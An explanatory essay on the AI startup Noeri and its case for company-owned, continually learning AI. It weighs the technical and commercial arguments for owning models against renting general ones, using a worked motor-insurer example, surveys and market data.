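# Noeri's case for AI that companies own and that keeps improving

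## What Noeri is, and the ideas its argument rests on

Noeri is an AI company that offers to help other organisations build AI systems from their own data, own those systems, and keep improving them in use. Yejin Choi and Carlos Guestrin, who are still professors of computer science at Stanford University, founded it in May 2026 and run it as co-chief executives. They launched it publicly on 16 November 2026 with $110 million from investors. In its press release, Noeri (2026) described itself as "a lab building self-improving AI". "Lab" here means a business that does research, as it usually does in the AI industry.

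Noeri is the plural of *noerus*, a Latin word the company translates as "intelligent, gifted with understanding". The name stands for the founders' belief that the future should have many AI systems with many owners, rather than one or a few dominant ones.

### The money and the people

Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that also has a stake in the AI developer Anthropic, led the funding round. *Noeri raises $110m from Menlo and Nvidia for self-improving AI* (Dina, 2026) lists four other venture firms as investors: Madrona Venture Group, Kindred Ventures, Wing Venture Capital and NEA. Nvidia, Snowflake and Cisco's investment arm were strategic investors, meaning companies that invest partly because of their own line of business. Nvidia sells the chips that most AI models run on, Cisco sells the networking equipment that connects machines in a data centre, and Snowflake sells a cloud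 service where companies store and search their data. A company that runs its own AI would need all three, from these suppliers or their competitors.

Noeri did not disclose its valuation, so outsiders cannot tell what share of the company the $110 million bought. Venky Ganesan, a partner at Menlo, told Kim (2026), in *Noeri AI*, that he invested because he considers it extremely rare for world-class academic research to go straight into corporate use.

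Choi studied computer engineering at Seoul National University and earned a doctorate in computer science at Cornell. She taught at the University of Washington, led research at the non-profit institute Ai2 and at Nvidia, and joined Stanford in 2025. She first became known for her work on commonsense reasoning, the everyday inferences people make without spelling them out, such as that a car with a smashed windscreen is probably not safe to drive. She later worked on pluralistic alignment, which tries to make AI systems reflect the differing values of different people instead of a single average. She holds a MacArthur fellowship, often called a "genius grant".

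Guestrin comes from the more industrial side of the field. He co-created XGBoost, a free software library that makes predictions by adding up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. It works especially well on tables of data, and an insurer might use it to flag suspicious claims. Guestrin also co-founded Turi, a machine learning company that Apple bought in 2016, and then led Apple's machine learning and AI work. He now directs the Stanford AI Lab, and Noeri is his seventh startup. Like Choi, he worked at the University of Washington before Stanford, and *Noeri raises $110M to help companies build living AI systems that self-improve* (Wheatley, 2026) traces their work on self-improving systems to those years.

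Noeri has offices in Palo Alto and Zurich. Its homepage, *The plural of intelligence*, lists seventeen founding team members besides the two chief executives. They include Prithviraj Ammanabrolu, a professor at the University of California San Diego who has worked on language agents for over a decade, and the machine learning researchers Danqi Chen, Andreas Krause and Jonas Hübotter. Several members of the team have published papers on how a model can keep learning after its release.

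### What Noeri published at launch

At launch, Noeri had a public website, an essay by the founders on their vision, a research page, job listings and a contact form that asks visitors which agent they want to improve or build. The homepage lists no customers or prices. Noeri had released no technical report on the product, and nobody outside the company had published a test of it. The press coverage dates from the launch and the day after, and no customer, price or result seems to have emerged by early December 2026.

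The founders have given one example of performance, from work with a microbiology and immunology team at Stanford that wanted a cheaper way to use the models of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Choi told Bloomberg that she and Guestrin built a small model that learned to use other models, and that it did better on the team's work than GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025, which has since been succeeded by newer ones. The project partly inspired Noeri. However, this is a founder's account of a research collaboration and does not measure the performance of what Noeri now sells.

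The product is known from short descriptions. Dina reports that Noeri's AI studies a company's data and how the company works, then proposes changes to the instructions, the tools, the choice of model for each step and, where worthwhile, the models themselves. Each proposal comes with an explanation, and a person approves it. The founders call the result a "living" system.

Noeri groups its research under four verbs. "Create" covers automating the building of AI, including systems that generate their own training data. "Own" covers how little data and computing power it takes to master a specialised field. "Evolve" covers learning after release without losing earlier abilities, and "Discover" covers teams of models that look for answers nobody has found. The company phrases these mostly as open questions ("How can AI keep learning after deployment without forgetting?"), but elsewhere on the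 same page it advertises some of the same abilities as features, saying that every task, failure and correction "becomes a lesson". Without a technical report, a reader cannot tell how much of the research agenda the product already contains.

### How a model learns, and when it stops

A motor insurer might receive a few thousand claims a week and want AI to help with them. Each claim arrives as a form, some photographs and a paragraph in the customer's own words. Someone has to work out what happened, check that the policy covers it, estimate the damage and decide what to pay.

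The insurer would use a large language model for much of this. Such a model is a program that continues a text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Its predictions depend on its weights, which are numbers set in training. A small model has a few billion weights, and the largest have more than a trillion. The model's ability to handle a claim comes from all of its weights acting together, and no single weight means "windscreen" or "fraud" in any simple way.

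The developer starts with random weights and lets the model guess the next word in real text. Suppose the text runs "a stone cracked my", the true next word is "windscreen", and the model gives that word a probability of 0.20. The training program turns the guess into an error score, the negative natural logarithm of the probability, which here is about 1.61. It then calculates, for each weight, how steeply the error would rise or fall if that weight went up slightly. This is the slope. Every weight then moves a very short way in the direction that lowers the error:

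*new weight = old weight − step size × slope*

After the step, the model might give "windscreen" a probability of 0.25, which lowers the error to about 1.39. Real steps are usually much smaller, and each averages over a large batch of text. The developer repeats this across trillions of words, then trains the model further on examples of good answers. Most developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, each answer gets a score, and updates make high-scoring answers more likely.

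When training ends, the developer usually freezes the weights, so everyone who uses that version of the model gets the same ones, whether on the first day or a year later.

An adjuster, the insurer's employee who settles claims, sees that the model has subtracted a customer's excess (the part of the loss the customer pays) twice. The adjuster types a correction, and the model gets the rest of that claim right because the correction is now part of the text it is working from. The next claim starts with new text that doesn't include the correction, and the weights haven't changed, so the model is as likely to make the same error as before.

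The insurer can get around this by storing the correction as a note that its software adds to every later request. Many AI products do something similar, and it often works, but the weights still do not change and the notes pile up. Noeri is referring to these frozen weights when it says, as Dina reports, that most AI models stop learning once their training ends. The system as a whole can still improve around a frozen model, and much of what Noeri describes is this kind of improvement.

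### Who holds the weights

Since weights are numbers, a model can be stored as a set of computer files. At two bytes per weight, a model with eight billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a single data centre chip. A model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes and needs many chips working together. Anyone with the files and big enough machines can run and alter the model.

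With a closed model, the developer keeps the files and sells access. The insurer's software sends the text of a claim to servers run by the developer or a partner cloud company and gets an answer back. The insurer typically pays by the amount of text sent and received. It needs no special hardware and can move to the developer's next model by changing a line or two of its software. The developer sets the price and terms and decides when to retire a version.

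An open-weight model is one whose files the insurer can download, under a licence that sets out what it may do with them. The insurer can run the model on its own machines, which keeps claims data on its premises, or on rented ones. That version stays available for as long as the insurer keeps a copy, but the insurer has to do the work of running it. Open-weight models are not always open-source, because many developers release the weights but keep back the training data and code. The insurer can use and change such a model but could not rebuild it from scratch.

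### Fine-tuning

A general model's training covers what a windscreen is, but not how a particular insurer treats a crack that began as an old chip. Fine-tuning is one way to teach it this. The insurer collects, say, 20,000 settled claims, pairs each with the adjuster's decision and the reason for it, and trains the model further on those pairs, using the same update rule as before on narrower material. The result is a new set of weights, and the insurer has the files if it began with an open-weight model.

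A lighter method leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on. Much of a language model consists of large square grids of weights. A grid of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million numbers. In the most common version of the method, low-rank adaptation, the insurer trains two thin grids instead, for instance 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096. Multiplying these together gives a correction for the whole original grid, but they contain only 131,072 numbers, less than 1 per cent as many. This makes training much cheaper, and the insurer could keep one add-on for theft and another for broken glass.

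Companies already sell tools for this. Wheatley compares Noeri with Thinking Machines Lab, the company of former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati. The lab's Tinker service lets customers fine-tune models in the cloud. Some developers of closed models have also sold fine-tuning, where the customer supplies the examples and the developer keeps the resulting weights.

An ordinary fine-tuned model is frozen again once the extra training ends. If the insurer changes its rule on old chips in the autumn, the model keeps applying the summer's rule until somebody retrains it or overrides the rule in its instructions. Continual learning, the focus of Noeri's work, would make such updates routine. The difficulty is avoiding catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new erases what the model learned earlier.

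### Agents and workflows

A model on its own only turns text into text, but settling a claim also requires opening the policy database, checking the date of the accident and perhaps asking the customer for another photograph. An agent, which is a model connected to tools, can do this by working in a loop. The model writes a request, such as a search for a policy number, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as new text. The loop repeats until the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit the insurer has set.

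The workflow is the arrangement around the models. At the insurer, a small, cheap model might sort each claim by type. An agent then gathers the policy details and checks the cover, a larger model drafts the decision, and an adjuster approves any payment over £2,000. The written instructions, the tools, the order of the steps and the £2,000 rule are all part of the workflow. The insurer can rewrite any of them in an afternoon without changing the models' weights.

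Suppose that claims from one chain of garages keep going wrong because its invoices list the parts in a separate table that the agent skips. According to Noeri, its system would find the pattern in the record of past work and propose a fix, such as a new line in the instructions, a tool that reads the table, a different model for that step, or a round of training on corrected invoices. Wheatley compares the approval that follows to the way programmers review AI-generated code before they accept it. Noeri's homepage, however, advertises "Your self-improvement loop, running in production" and does not mention a reviewer.

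According to Dina, the company promises that customers keep ownership of their data and of any workflow or model built with the system. For the insurer, this would cover the instructions, the tool that reads the table and any add-on trained on its own claims. But Noeri's system works with both open-weight and closed models. If a closed model drafts the decisions, the developer keeps the weights and the insurer continues to rent the model for that step.

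## Noeri's case for owned, continually improving AI

Most companies rent a general AI model from one of a few developers, and Choi and Guestrin object to this. They argue that renting makes companies choose between high prices and poor results, ties them to a supplier that also serves their competitors, and wastes what the AI could learn from their work. They also think the world would be worse off if everybody relied on the same AI. They say companies and scientific teams should instead build specialised systems, own them and keep improving them.

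### Price and quality

Dina quotes Guestrin as saying that every company Noeri talks to is "riding the same curve", meaning that it can pay more for the best model or accept worse results from a cheaper one. The curve plots the quality of work from every model on sale against its price. A buyer can choose any point on the curve but can't get better work than it shows for a given price. Choi described the same choice to Bloomberg, and according to Wheatley's summary, some organisations cannot afford the fees for the most capable models.

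The motor insurer's position shows why the choice is awkward. To take made-up figures, suppose a leading model costs 30p per claim and gets 97 claims in 100 right, while a cheap one costs 3p and gets 92 right. Each wrong decision costs the insurer £8 to put right. The full cost of a claim is then:

*full cost = price + error rate × cost of an error*

This comes to 54p for the leading model and 67p for the cheap one, so the insurer should choose the leading model even though it costs ten times as much. If each error cost less than £5.40, the cheap model would be the better buy.

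Noeri is in effect promising a point above the curve. A specialised system that cost 4p per claim and got 97 in 100 right would bring the full cost down to 28p. This is plausible because a general model's weights also have to cover subjects the insurer never asks about, such as organic chemistry and French poetry. Noeri says on its homepage that it measures quality and cost on each customer's own work, not on a public benchmark, so a customer should be able to see whether the promise holds.

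The saving also depends on volume. At 3,000 claims a week, 26p per claim is worth about £40,000 a year, and the insurer would have to use some of that to pay Noeri and any engineers it needed to look after the system. An insurer with ten times as many claims would save ten times as much, and its system might cost little more to build. So the argument is strongest for organisations that do a great deal of one kind of work.

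According to Wheatley, the small model in the founders' example from a Stanford microbiology team outperformed GPT-5 by learning to use OpenAI's older models. If the result holds up, it supports the claim about price and quality. It offers little support for the claim about ownership, because the team would have owned at most the small model and still rented OpenAI's.

### The consultant who advises everyone

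In their vision essay, the founders compare a single, centralised AI to a consultant who advises all of a company's competitors, can change the terms at will and "can never be brought in-house". In a passage that Wheatley quotes, they write that few companies would build their core operations on such a person.

The point about competitors is mainly that renting the same model gives no company an advantage over the others. If every motor insurer rents it, an improvement reaches all of them on the same day. There seems to be less danger that the supplier will learn a company's methods and pass them on, since the main developers' standard business terms rule out training on customers' data by default. But an insurer that settles claims unusually well would still be doing more and more of that work with a tool its rivals can also rent.

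Noeri's point about terms is easier to accept. A developer can raise its prices or retire the version the insurer has spent months testing, and the insurer then has to test the next one. The insurer could offer a human consultant a job, but it can't buy the weights of a closed model at any ordinary price.

The comparison fits a world with one supplier better than the present market. Several developers sell models of similar quality, which limits how much any of them can raise prices, and the insurer can also download open-weight models. Companies often share suppliers for important work, too. Rival insurers use the same auditors and cloud services, and nobody thinks this is reckless. The founders' argument depends on AI being more central to the business than an audit is. That seems right for an insurer whose AI decides claims, but the argument is much weaker for a company that mostly uses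 AI to write up meetings.

Some of the comparison also applies to Noeri. It could serve two rival insurers, and it sets its own terms. Noeri promises on its homepage that a customer's AIs will "remain entirely yours", but it has not said whether this includes the software that studies the customer's work and proposes improvements. If it doesn't, an insurer that left Noeri would still own a good system, but the system would stop improving unless the insurer's own staff took over that work.

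### Lessons from work

Suppose the insurer's adjusters correct 5 per cent of the AI's decisions. They would make 150 corrections a week, or 7,800 a year, each pairing a real claim with a better answer. The insurer already pays for this work, because the adjusters would have to fix those claims anyway. A frozen model can repeat the same mistakes the next week. Noeri claims that the AI can improve from this everyday use, with little need for people to label examples specially.

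This is probably the founders' best argument for specialised AI. The insurer's rule on old chips exists only in its own records and its adjusters' memories, so the developer's next model may reason better about claims and still lack that rule.

"Waste" is a little strong, though, because the insurer can still keep the corrections as notes for a rented model or use them later to train its own. Most companies lack people who can turn thousands of corrections into a better system. Choi told Kim that very few experts currently know how to develop AI, and that Noeri wants all kinds of organisations to be able to build AI suited to their own expertise. So Noeri has to automate part of those experts' job, and its promise of a system that improves itself is partly a promise that companies can spend less on engineers.

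The founders use the word "living" to mean that the system adapts as it is used. The word also connects the product to a larger idea in their essay, that intelligence should grow as life and culture have grown.

### Many intelligences

The founders called their essay *The Plural of Intelligence*. The title, like the company's name, expresses the idea that there can be many kinds of intelligence. In the extract on Noeri's homepage, they imagine a great variety of AI systems, "built and owned by those who know their problems best". They contrast this with a single superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people at almost everything) owned by a few, "whose blind spots become the world's blind spots".

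Diversity has practical value in culture, as it does in life. In the first half of the twentieth century, most exported bananas were of one variety, Gros Michel, which growers propagated from cuttings. The plants were nearly genetically identical, so a soil fungus that could kill one could kill them all, and by the 1960s the export trade had to switch to another variety. Similarly, one society may have kept up a craft or a way of farming that another gave up and later needs.

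The same reasoning applies to AI. If twenty insurers use the same model, and it has a 10 per cent chance of missing a new kind of fraud, there is a 10 per cent chance that they all miss it. If they use twenty models with the same miss rate but independent errors, that chance falls to 1 in 100 billion billion. The average number of misses is two in both cases, so variety does not make the models more accurate, but with different models at least one insurer will almost certainly notice the fraud and can warn the others. Real errors are never fully independent, and whether real systems differ enough for this to work is an empirical question.

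The founders also worry about concentrated power. At a September 2026 summit held by Madrona, which has since invested in Noeri, Guestrin argued that one or two companies that own the models cannot be allowed to control the future of intelligence. Similar worries predate Noeri. In *How AI Fails Us*, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021) argued that the dominant vision of AI tends to concentrate power, resources and decisions in "an engineering elite".

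Noeri's case only partly matches that of Siddarth and colleagues, who also objected to the goal of large autonomous systems that outperform people and preferred AI that adds to human creativity and cooperation. A system that trains its own models and builds its own tools is in some ways closer to what they criticised. Having a person approve each change would bring it closer to what they preferred.

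At the insurer, "those who know their problems best" are the adjusters, but the company alone would own the AI that learned from their corrections. Moving power from a few AI developers to a much larger number of companies would be a real change, but that power would not necessarily reach the people whose knowledge made the system good.

### Where scientific discovery fits

Noeri describes itself as a lab for science as well as for business. Dina says the company wants its AI to form hypotheses, run experiments and learn from the results. The AI might look for a new protein or molecule, or work on a complicated technical system. Noeri expects small models built for the job to keep the cost of such searches down.

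The founders' clearest case for learning after release comes from science. If nobody knows which molecule will block an enzyme, existing text doesn't contain the answer, so the system has to learn from experiments as they come in. Cost matters too, because a search may need many attempts. Suppose one candidate molecule in 50,000 works and a team has £10,000 to spend. If a large model costs £1 per candidate, the team can afford to try 10,000 and has about an 18 per cent chance of finding at least one that works. At 5p per candidate, it can afford 200,000, and the chance rises to about 98 per cent.

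That calculation assumes the cheap model's candidates are as good as the expensive one's and that checking them costs nothing. If each candidate needed a £50 laboratory test, the same £10,000 would pay for about 196 candidates from the expensive model and just under 200 from the cheap one. The team would then do better with whichever model produced better candidates. So the case for cheap models is strongest where a computer can check the candidates.

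Ownership is harder to defend in science than in business. An insurer gains when its rivals can't copy its methods, whereas science moves faster when laboratories share what they find. A research team might well want to keep its model's weights so that it can inspect the model and repeat an experiment years later, but it could do this even if other laboratories had copies too.

### The argument in steps

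The founders have not set out their case as a formal argument. It can be rebuilt roughly as follows:

1. On a company's own work, a specialised system can match or beat the best general model at a lower cost.
2. A system that learns from that work will end up better at it than one that does not.
3. A company that relies on an outside supplier for its core work puts its advantage and its freedom of action at risk.
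4. Owning the system removes most of that risk.
5. Therefore, companies should own specialised AI that keeps learning.
6. If many companies do so, the world will have many different AI systems.
7. Many different systems with many owners are better for the world than one superintelligence owned by a few.
8. Therefore, the world also gains when companies build and own their AI.

The claims about cost, quality and learning are technical, and experiments could settle them for a given task. The claims about suppliers are commercial and depend on prices, contracts and competition, so they may be true of a large insurer but false of a small accountancy firm. The preference for many systems over one is moral, although it rests partly on a factual belief about blind spots. Someone could accept all the technical claims and still think that a single, carefully supervised AI would be safer.

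The conclusion that companies should own AI that keeps learning combines ownership with continual learning, but a company can easily have either without the other. An insurer could download an open-weight model, fine-tune it on its claims and leave it unchanged for five years, in which case it would own a system that doesn't keep learning. The same insurer probably already rents a system that does, because hosted spam filters routinely learn from the messages that users mark as junk. The benefits of learning are a reason to want a system that learns, whoever owns it, so the case for ownership has to come from the risks of relying on a supplier.

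The weakest step in Noeri's argument is the one from many owners to many different systems. Twenty insurers might all start with the same popular open-weight model and train it on similar claims. Their systems would be near-copies, and a blind spot in the original model could survive in all of them. Continual learning wouldn't necessarily make them more different. Systems that learn from similar work under similar pressures may grow more alike, just as sharks and dolphins evolved similar shapes from very different ancestors because both have to swim fast.

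The essay's choice between countless intelligences and a single one also leaves out the current situation, in which several large developers compete. There can be some variety without customers owning anything, if they rent from different developers.

Finally, the moral argument gives an individual company very little reason to buy. If the insurer chooses an unusual model, it pays the full cost, while everyone shares the benefit of greater variety. Most companies will choose whatever works best for them, so the plural future the founders want depends heavily on their being right about cost and quality. If renting is cheaper and better, few companies will build their own AI just to reduce the world's blind spots.

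### Others who make similar arguments

Wheatley names Thinking Machines Lab as another supporter of a future with many models. Customers of its Tinker service do more of the work themselves than Noeri's do. The customer writes the training procedure and chooses the data and the scoring, and Thinking Machines runs the job on its own machines, starting from an open-weight model. The customer can then download the result, a small add-on of the kind low-rank adaptation produces.

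Tinker suits an organisation that already has machine learning researchers, who decide what the model should learn. Noeri offers to work that out from the record of past work, and to change the instructions and tools as well as the models. An insurer that used Tinker could own its add-on, but the add-on would not change until somebody trained it again. Tinker therefore fits the founders' case for ownership and variety, but leaves the customer to arrange any continual learning.

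Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella made the commercial argument for control more bluntly at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. He argued that a firm must be able to put its tacit knowledge, the things its staff know but have never written down, into the weights of a model it controls. Otherwise, in his view, the firm has no sovereignty and loses value to the company that makes the model.

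This is close to the consultant comparison but goes further in one respect. Nadella specifically wanted the knowledge in the weights, while Noeri would often leave the weights alone and put what it learns into instructions or tools. Nadella was also talking about each firm's independence, which is compatible with most firms adapting the same few models. Microsoft has a commercial interest in both sides of the question, because it rents out the computing power a firm would need to train and run its own model and also sells access to OpenAI's closed models.

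## The case for renting a general model

Companies spend most of their AI money with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, three developers of general models. This is reasonable because general models improve quickly, their developers can spread large costs over many customers, and a company can adapt or replace a rented model without training anything.

### Keeping up with general models

A company that trains its own model has to keep up with developers that spend billions of dollars a year on theirs. It has to pay for retraining each time it wants to build on a better open-weight model, and its own model's accuracy can drift in the meantime as the work changes. For example, if garages raise their prices, a model trained on last year's repair bills will underestimate this year's.

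The made-up figures for the motor insurer show how a specialised system's advantage can shrink. The insurer's system has a full cost of 28p per claim, against 54p for the leading general model, and saves about £40,000 a year. Suppose a new general model gets 97 claims in 100 right and costs 10p per claim to run. Its full cost is 34p, so the specialised system now saves about £9,000 a year. If the new model instead costs 15p to run and gets 99 in 100 right, its full cost is 23p, and the insurer would save money by replacing the specialised system it paid for.

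The best-known example is BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-weight model that the financial data company Bloomberg announced in March 2023. Bloomberg trained it from scratch on general text and its own archive of financial documents. OpenAI had released GPT-4, a general model, about two weeks earlier. Researchers at Queen's University in Canada and J.P. Morgan soon compared the two on public tests of financial language, and GPT-4 did better on most of them. On questions that required calculations from company reports, GPT-4 got about 76 per cent right, against 43 per cent for BloombergGPT. Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) cite BloombergGPT and Walmart's retail model Wallaby as examples from a time when many people expected companies to build most of their AI themselves.

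Few companies would build a specialised model that way now. Most would fine-tune an open-weight model that already has general abilities, which costs a tiny fraction as much, and they could do it again when a better one came out. Still, Bloomberg had money, skilled engineers and decades of data, and its model trailed a general one on most of these tests from the day it was released.

Noeri would probably reply that its customers don't have to commit to one model. It lists "Upgrades tools & models" among its system's functions, and the insurer could use the new general model for whichever steps it did best. This works better for the workflow than for any model the insurer has trained, because a low-rank add-on corrects one particular set of weights and a new base model needs a new add-on. The insurer would keep its file of corrected claims and could use it to train or test the replacement.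 That file may well be worth more than the weights, and an insurer that rents a model can build one too.

### Sharing the fixed costs

A developer pays for research, security and safety testing once per model, however many customers it has. If a round of safety tests costs £20 million and 200,000 businesses use the model, each business's share is £100. An insurer with its own model couldn't afford the same tests, so it would test much less. It also couldn't rely entirely on the original developer's results, because further training can weaken the safeguards the developer tested.

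Hardware works in a similar way. In September 2026, VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026) surveyed people who work at or consult for organisations with at least 100 employees. Among those running AI in production, 81 per cent said that the GPUs they use (the chips that run AI models) sit idle at least half the time. A chip that is idle half the time costs twice as much per claim as one that is always busy. A big developer can keep its chips busier because its customers need them at different hours. But the insurer could also get much of this benefit by paying a hosting company per request to run an open-weight model.

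Security also affects which products companies adopt. Fu, McIlwain and Ramaswami (2026), in *Harnessing Enterprise Value*, surveyed 150 senior decision-makers for Madrona, now one of Noeri's investors. They found that 83 per cent of companies move fewer than half of their AI trials into full use. The most common reason for failure was difficulty connecting the product to existing systems, followed by security and compliance. "Didn't work as promised" came sixth. This is awkward for a startup that sells better results, since poor results seldom stop a trial. An established supplier has usually passed many customers' security reviews already, while Noeri has to start from the beginning.

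Noeri's homepage doesn't mention security or safety testing. The founders' warning about blind spots is a partial reply, because when one developer tests a model for all its customers, a fault it misses can affect all of them. But an insurer that does little testing of its own could easily miss the same fault and several others.

### Adapting a model without training it

The insurer can give a rented model its rule on old chips by writing the rule into the instructions. If it has too many rules for that, it can use retrieval. Software splits the insurer's manuals and past corrections into short passages and turns each into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When a claim arrives, the software converts it the same way, finds the closest passages and adds them to the request. A claim about a crack that began as an old chip would then reach the model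 along with the rule on old chips. Products with a memory often fetch their saved notes in much the same way.

Adding rules to each claim costs little. Developers charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. Closed models cost an average of about $0.70 per million tokens, according to 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), a Chinese news report on a survey by Menlo Ventures. At that price, adding 3,000 tokens of rules to each of the insurer's 3,000 weekly claims would cost about $6 a week. A leading model might cost ten times as much, or about $63 a week, which is still much less than an engineer's salary.

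Tully and colleagues found that writing better instructions was the most common way to customise a model in 2025, with retrieval second. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning were still niche. The popularity of the simple methods suggests that many companies find them good enough, though it doesn't prove that they work best.

Retrieval can fetch the wrong passage, and the model can fail to use the right one. A harder problem is that hundreds of corrections may contain a pattern that no single passage describes. For example, adjusters might be slightly more generous to customers with long records, even though nobody has written this down. Training can pick up such a pattern, and so can software that analyzes the corrections together and drafts a new rule.

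Noeri promises "Not just prompts" on its homepage, and says its system also refines its tools and the way it coordinates models. But a company can do all of this with a rented model. According to Dina, Noeri changes the models themselves only where doing so is worthwhile, so it seems to accept that training is often unnecessary.

chiefmartec (2026), a newsletter on marketing technology, estimates that off-the-shelf marketing tools get companies that sell to consumers 80 per cent of the way. The other 20 per cent, which sets them apart from competitors, comes from work such as matching the brand's voice, setting their own safeguards and connecting their own data. This fits Noeri's view that a company's advantage lies in its own knowledge, but a company could do all three with a rented model.

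### What the developers offer

The large developers now sell tools for this kind of customisation. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, names OpenAI's Agents SDK and Responses API, Google's Enterprise Agent Platform, and Anthropic's Claude Platform and Agent Skills. These tools help a company connect a model to its software and run it as an agent. With Agent Skills, a company can package its instructions and scripts for a particular job, and the model loads them when that job comes up. The insurer could have one package for theft and another for broken glass, much as it could have had two low-rank add-ons.

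Some developers have also let customers train closed models. In 2024, Anthropic offered fine-tuning of a small model, Claude 3 Haiku, through Amazon's cloud service, and Google sold tuning of some Gemini models through its own cloud service. In 2025, OpenAI introduced reinforcement fine-tuning for its o4-mini model. The customer supplied tasks and a way to score the answers, and OpenAI trained the model to score higher. These services have usually covered only some of a developer's models, often the smaller ones, so the insurer would need to check which models it could train today.

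Hosted fine-tuning narrows the gap between renting and owning. An insurer could get a model trained on its own claims without running any machines. But it wouldn't get the weights, so it couldn't move the model elsewhere or keep using it after the developer withdrew it. Noeri's offer differs mainly in that customers can own what they train, and the system is meant to determine automatically when more training is worthwhile.

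### Freedom to switch

Renting makes it easier to change models when a better one appears. The Chinese newspaper report *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026) cites Menlo partner Deedy Das's view that the strongest models win most of the spending but no company's lead is permanent. If Das is right, an insurer that rents can switch when another company takes the lead, while one that has built everything around a single model may be stuck with it.

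Companies seem to keep their options open. Fu and colleagues found that 77 per cent review their AI suppliers at least every six months or on a rolling basis. They also found that 78 per cent pay Microsoft, 63 per cent OpenAI, 60 per cent Anthropic and 45 per cent Google, so the average company pays two or three of these four. But a review may not lead to a switch, and some of these payments overlap because Microsoft also sells access to OpenAI's models.

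The more a company customises its rented model, the harder the model usually becomes to replace. Instructions that work well with one model may work badly with another, and an insurer that builds its agents on a developer's own platform may have to rebuild parts of them if it leaves. Noeri could reply that switching is part of its system's normal work, since Wheatley reports that the system can suggest a different model for a single step.

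### What companies actually do

Menlo Ventures, which led Noeri's funding round, publishes a yearly survey of how companies use AI. For the 2025 edition, Menlo and an independent research firm surveyed 495 decision-makers at US companies that November. Tully and colleagues reported that companies bought rather than built the AI for 76 per cent of their uses, up from 53 per cent in 2024.

"Bought" here means a ready-made product, such as a coding assistant. An insurer that wrote its own claims software around a rented model would count as a builder. One that bought claims software from a startup would count as a buyer, even if the startup had trained its own model. Cursor, a popular AI coding tool, for example, uses a model that its maker developed from a Chinese open-weight one. The 76 per cent figure therefore shows that companies like finished products, but it is poor evidence about whether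 they prefer general models to specialised ones.

Menlo Ventures' next edition, *2026* (2026), draws on a September 2026 survey of roughly 400 US decision-makers who together control more than $4 billion of AI spending, according to SaaStr's *AI Spend Hit $177 Billion This Year* (2026). Menlo estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google receive 69 per cent of what companies spend on using AI, up from 50 per cent a year earlier. Open-weight models account for 19 per cent of usage but only 4 per cent of spending on models.

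That 4 per cent makes open-weight models look less important than they are. They cost about $0.13 per million tokens, against $0.70 for closed ones, and this alone explains the low figure:

*(19 × 0.13) ÷ (19 × 0.13 + 81 × 0.70) ≈ 4 per cent*

The share of usage rose from 11 per cent in 2025, but the trend is only approximate because Menlo's earlier edition based its market shares on estimated spending. Databricks, a data company that sells tools for running and training open-weight models, found a much steeper rise. Blake (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*, reports that by Databricks' figures the open-weight share of companies' token traffic rose from 7.3 per cent in July 2026 to 30.9 per cent in November. Token counts can jump when a few large users change models, so this doesn't mean that four times as many companies were using open-weight models.

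Developers can use an open-weight model without adapting it, so the share who train models further is more relevant. According to 观察者网, Menlo's survey found that 10 per cent of AI developers did further training on a model in 2026, up from 6 per cent in 2025. Of those, 91 per cent relied on outside partners. The low share of developers doing this training supports the case for renting, but their reliance on partners suggests that Noeri has found a real, if still small, market.

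Menlo has a financial interest in both approaches. Its 2025 report marks Anthropic as a Menlo investment, and on the page of the 2026 edition Menlo congratulates Anthropic on its stock market listing in a banner that reads "From your partners at Menlo Ventures". Menlo gains when companies rent Anthropic's models, and it will gain if Noeri persuades them to build their own. Both investments can succeed, since a Noeri customer may still rent a closed model for some steps. But Menlo's estimate that Anthropic's share of companies' spending on rented models rose from 40 to 55 per cent in a year makes one of its own investments look good.

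VentureBeat, a technology news outlet, has no obvious stake in the answer. In its August 2026 survey, 162 companies named the main platform they use to build and run agents. By Marshall's figures, 110 of them, about two-thirds, chose one from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The sample is small, and a company can use a developer's platform and still train models elsewhere, but the result is consistent with Menlo's on where most companies start. All such figures call for caution, because 27 per cent of respondents to VentureBeat's September survey could not say with confidence which of their models were open-weight.

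### What evidence could settle

Surveys show what companies choose, and companies can choose badly. Some of the disagreement is about facts that the insurer could test.

To compare quality per pound, it could run the same new claims through a specialised system and the best rented model, giving each the same documents and engineering time. It would need many claims, because at around 97 per cent accuracy two separate samples of 1,000 could easily differ by a percentage point by chance. It should also repeat the test six months later with the best general model available then, since the case for renting depends heavily on the pace of improvement.

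Testing whether learning lasts takes longer. The insurer could correct an error in March, then check in September whether the system still gets similar claims right and whether it has become worse at anything else. The insurer should also run this test on a rented model with a good system for storing notes, because Noeri's case for training is weak if stored notes work just as well.

The insurer could check whether changes are safe by slipping some harmful proposals in among the real ones and counting how many its tests and reviewers catch. It could find out how much control it has by trying to run the system for a month without help from Noeri or any model developer.

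## Whether small specialised systems match the best general models at lower cost

Small specialised systems have beaten much larger general models on some narrow jobs, in one well-documented case at about a third of the cost. The best examples depended on a large general model, which they either called during the work or learned from beforehand. Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about whether the specialised tools that companies sell for broad fields, such as medicine, are better than general models.

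### The founders' example

Noeri's own evidence is the Stanford microbiology project, in which, by Wheatley's account, a small model fine-tuned to use OpenAI's older models beat GPT-5. The public accounts cite no paper and don't include what the team's projects were, how many tasks the founders tried, or either system's score or cost. If, for example, the small system got 14 of 20 tasks right and GPT-5 got 11, the difference could easily be luck. The small model could also have been allowed to search and try again while GPT-5 answered only once, so much of the gain might come from the extra attempts. The small system may not have been cheaper either, since three calls to an older model can cost more than one call to a new one.

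Choi has published research on similar systems with people now on Noeri's founding team. That research shows how a small model can learn to use larger ones, though the Stanford system may have worked differently.

### Why a system has to learn which model to use

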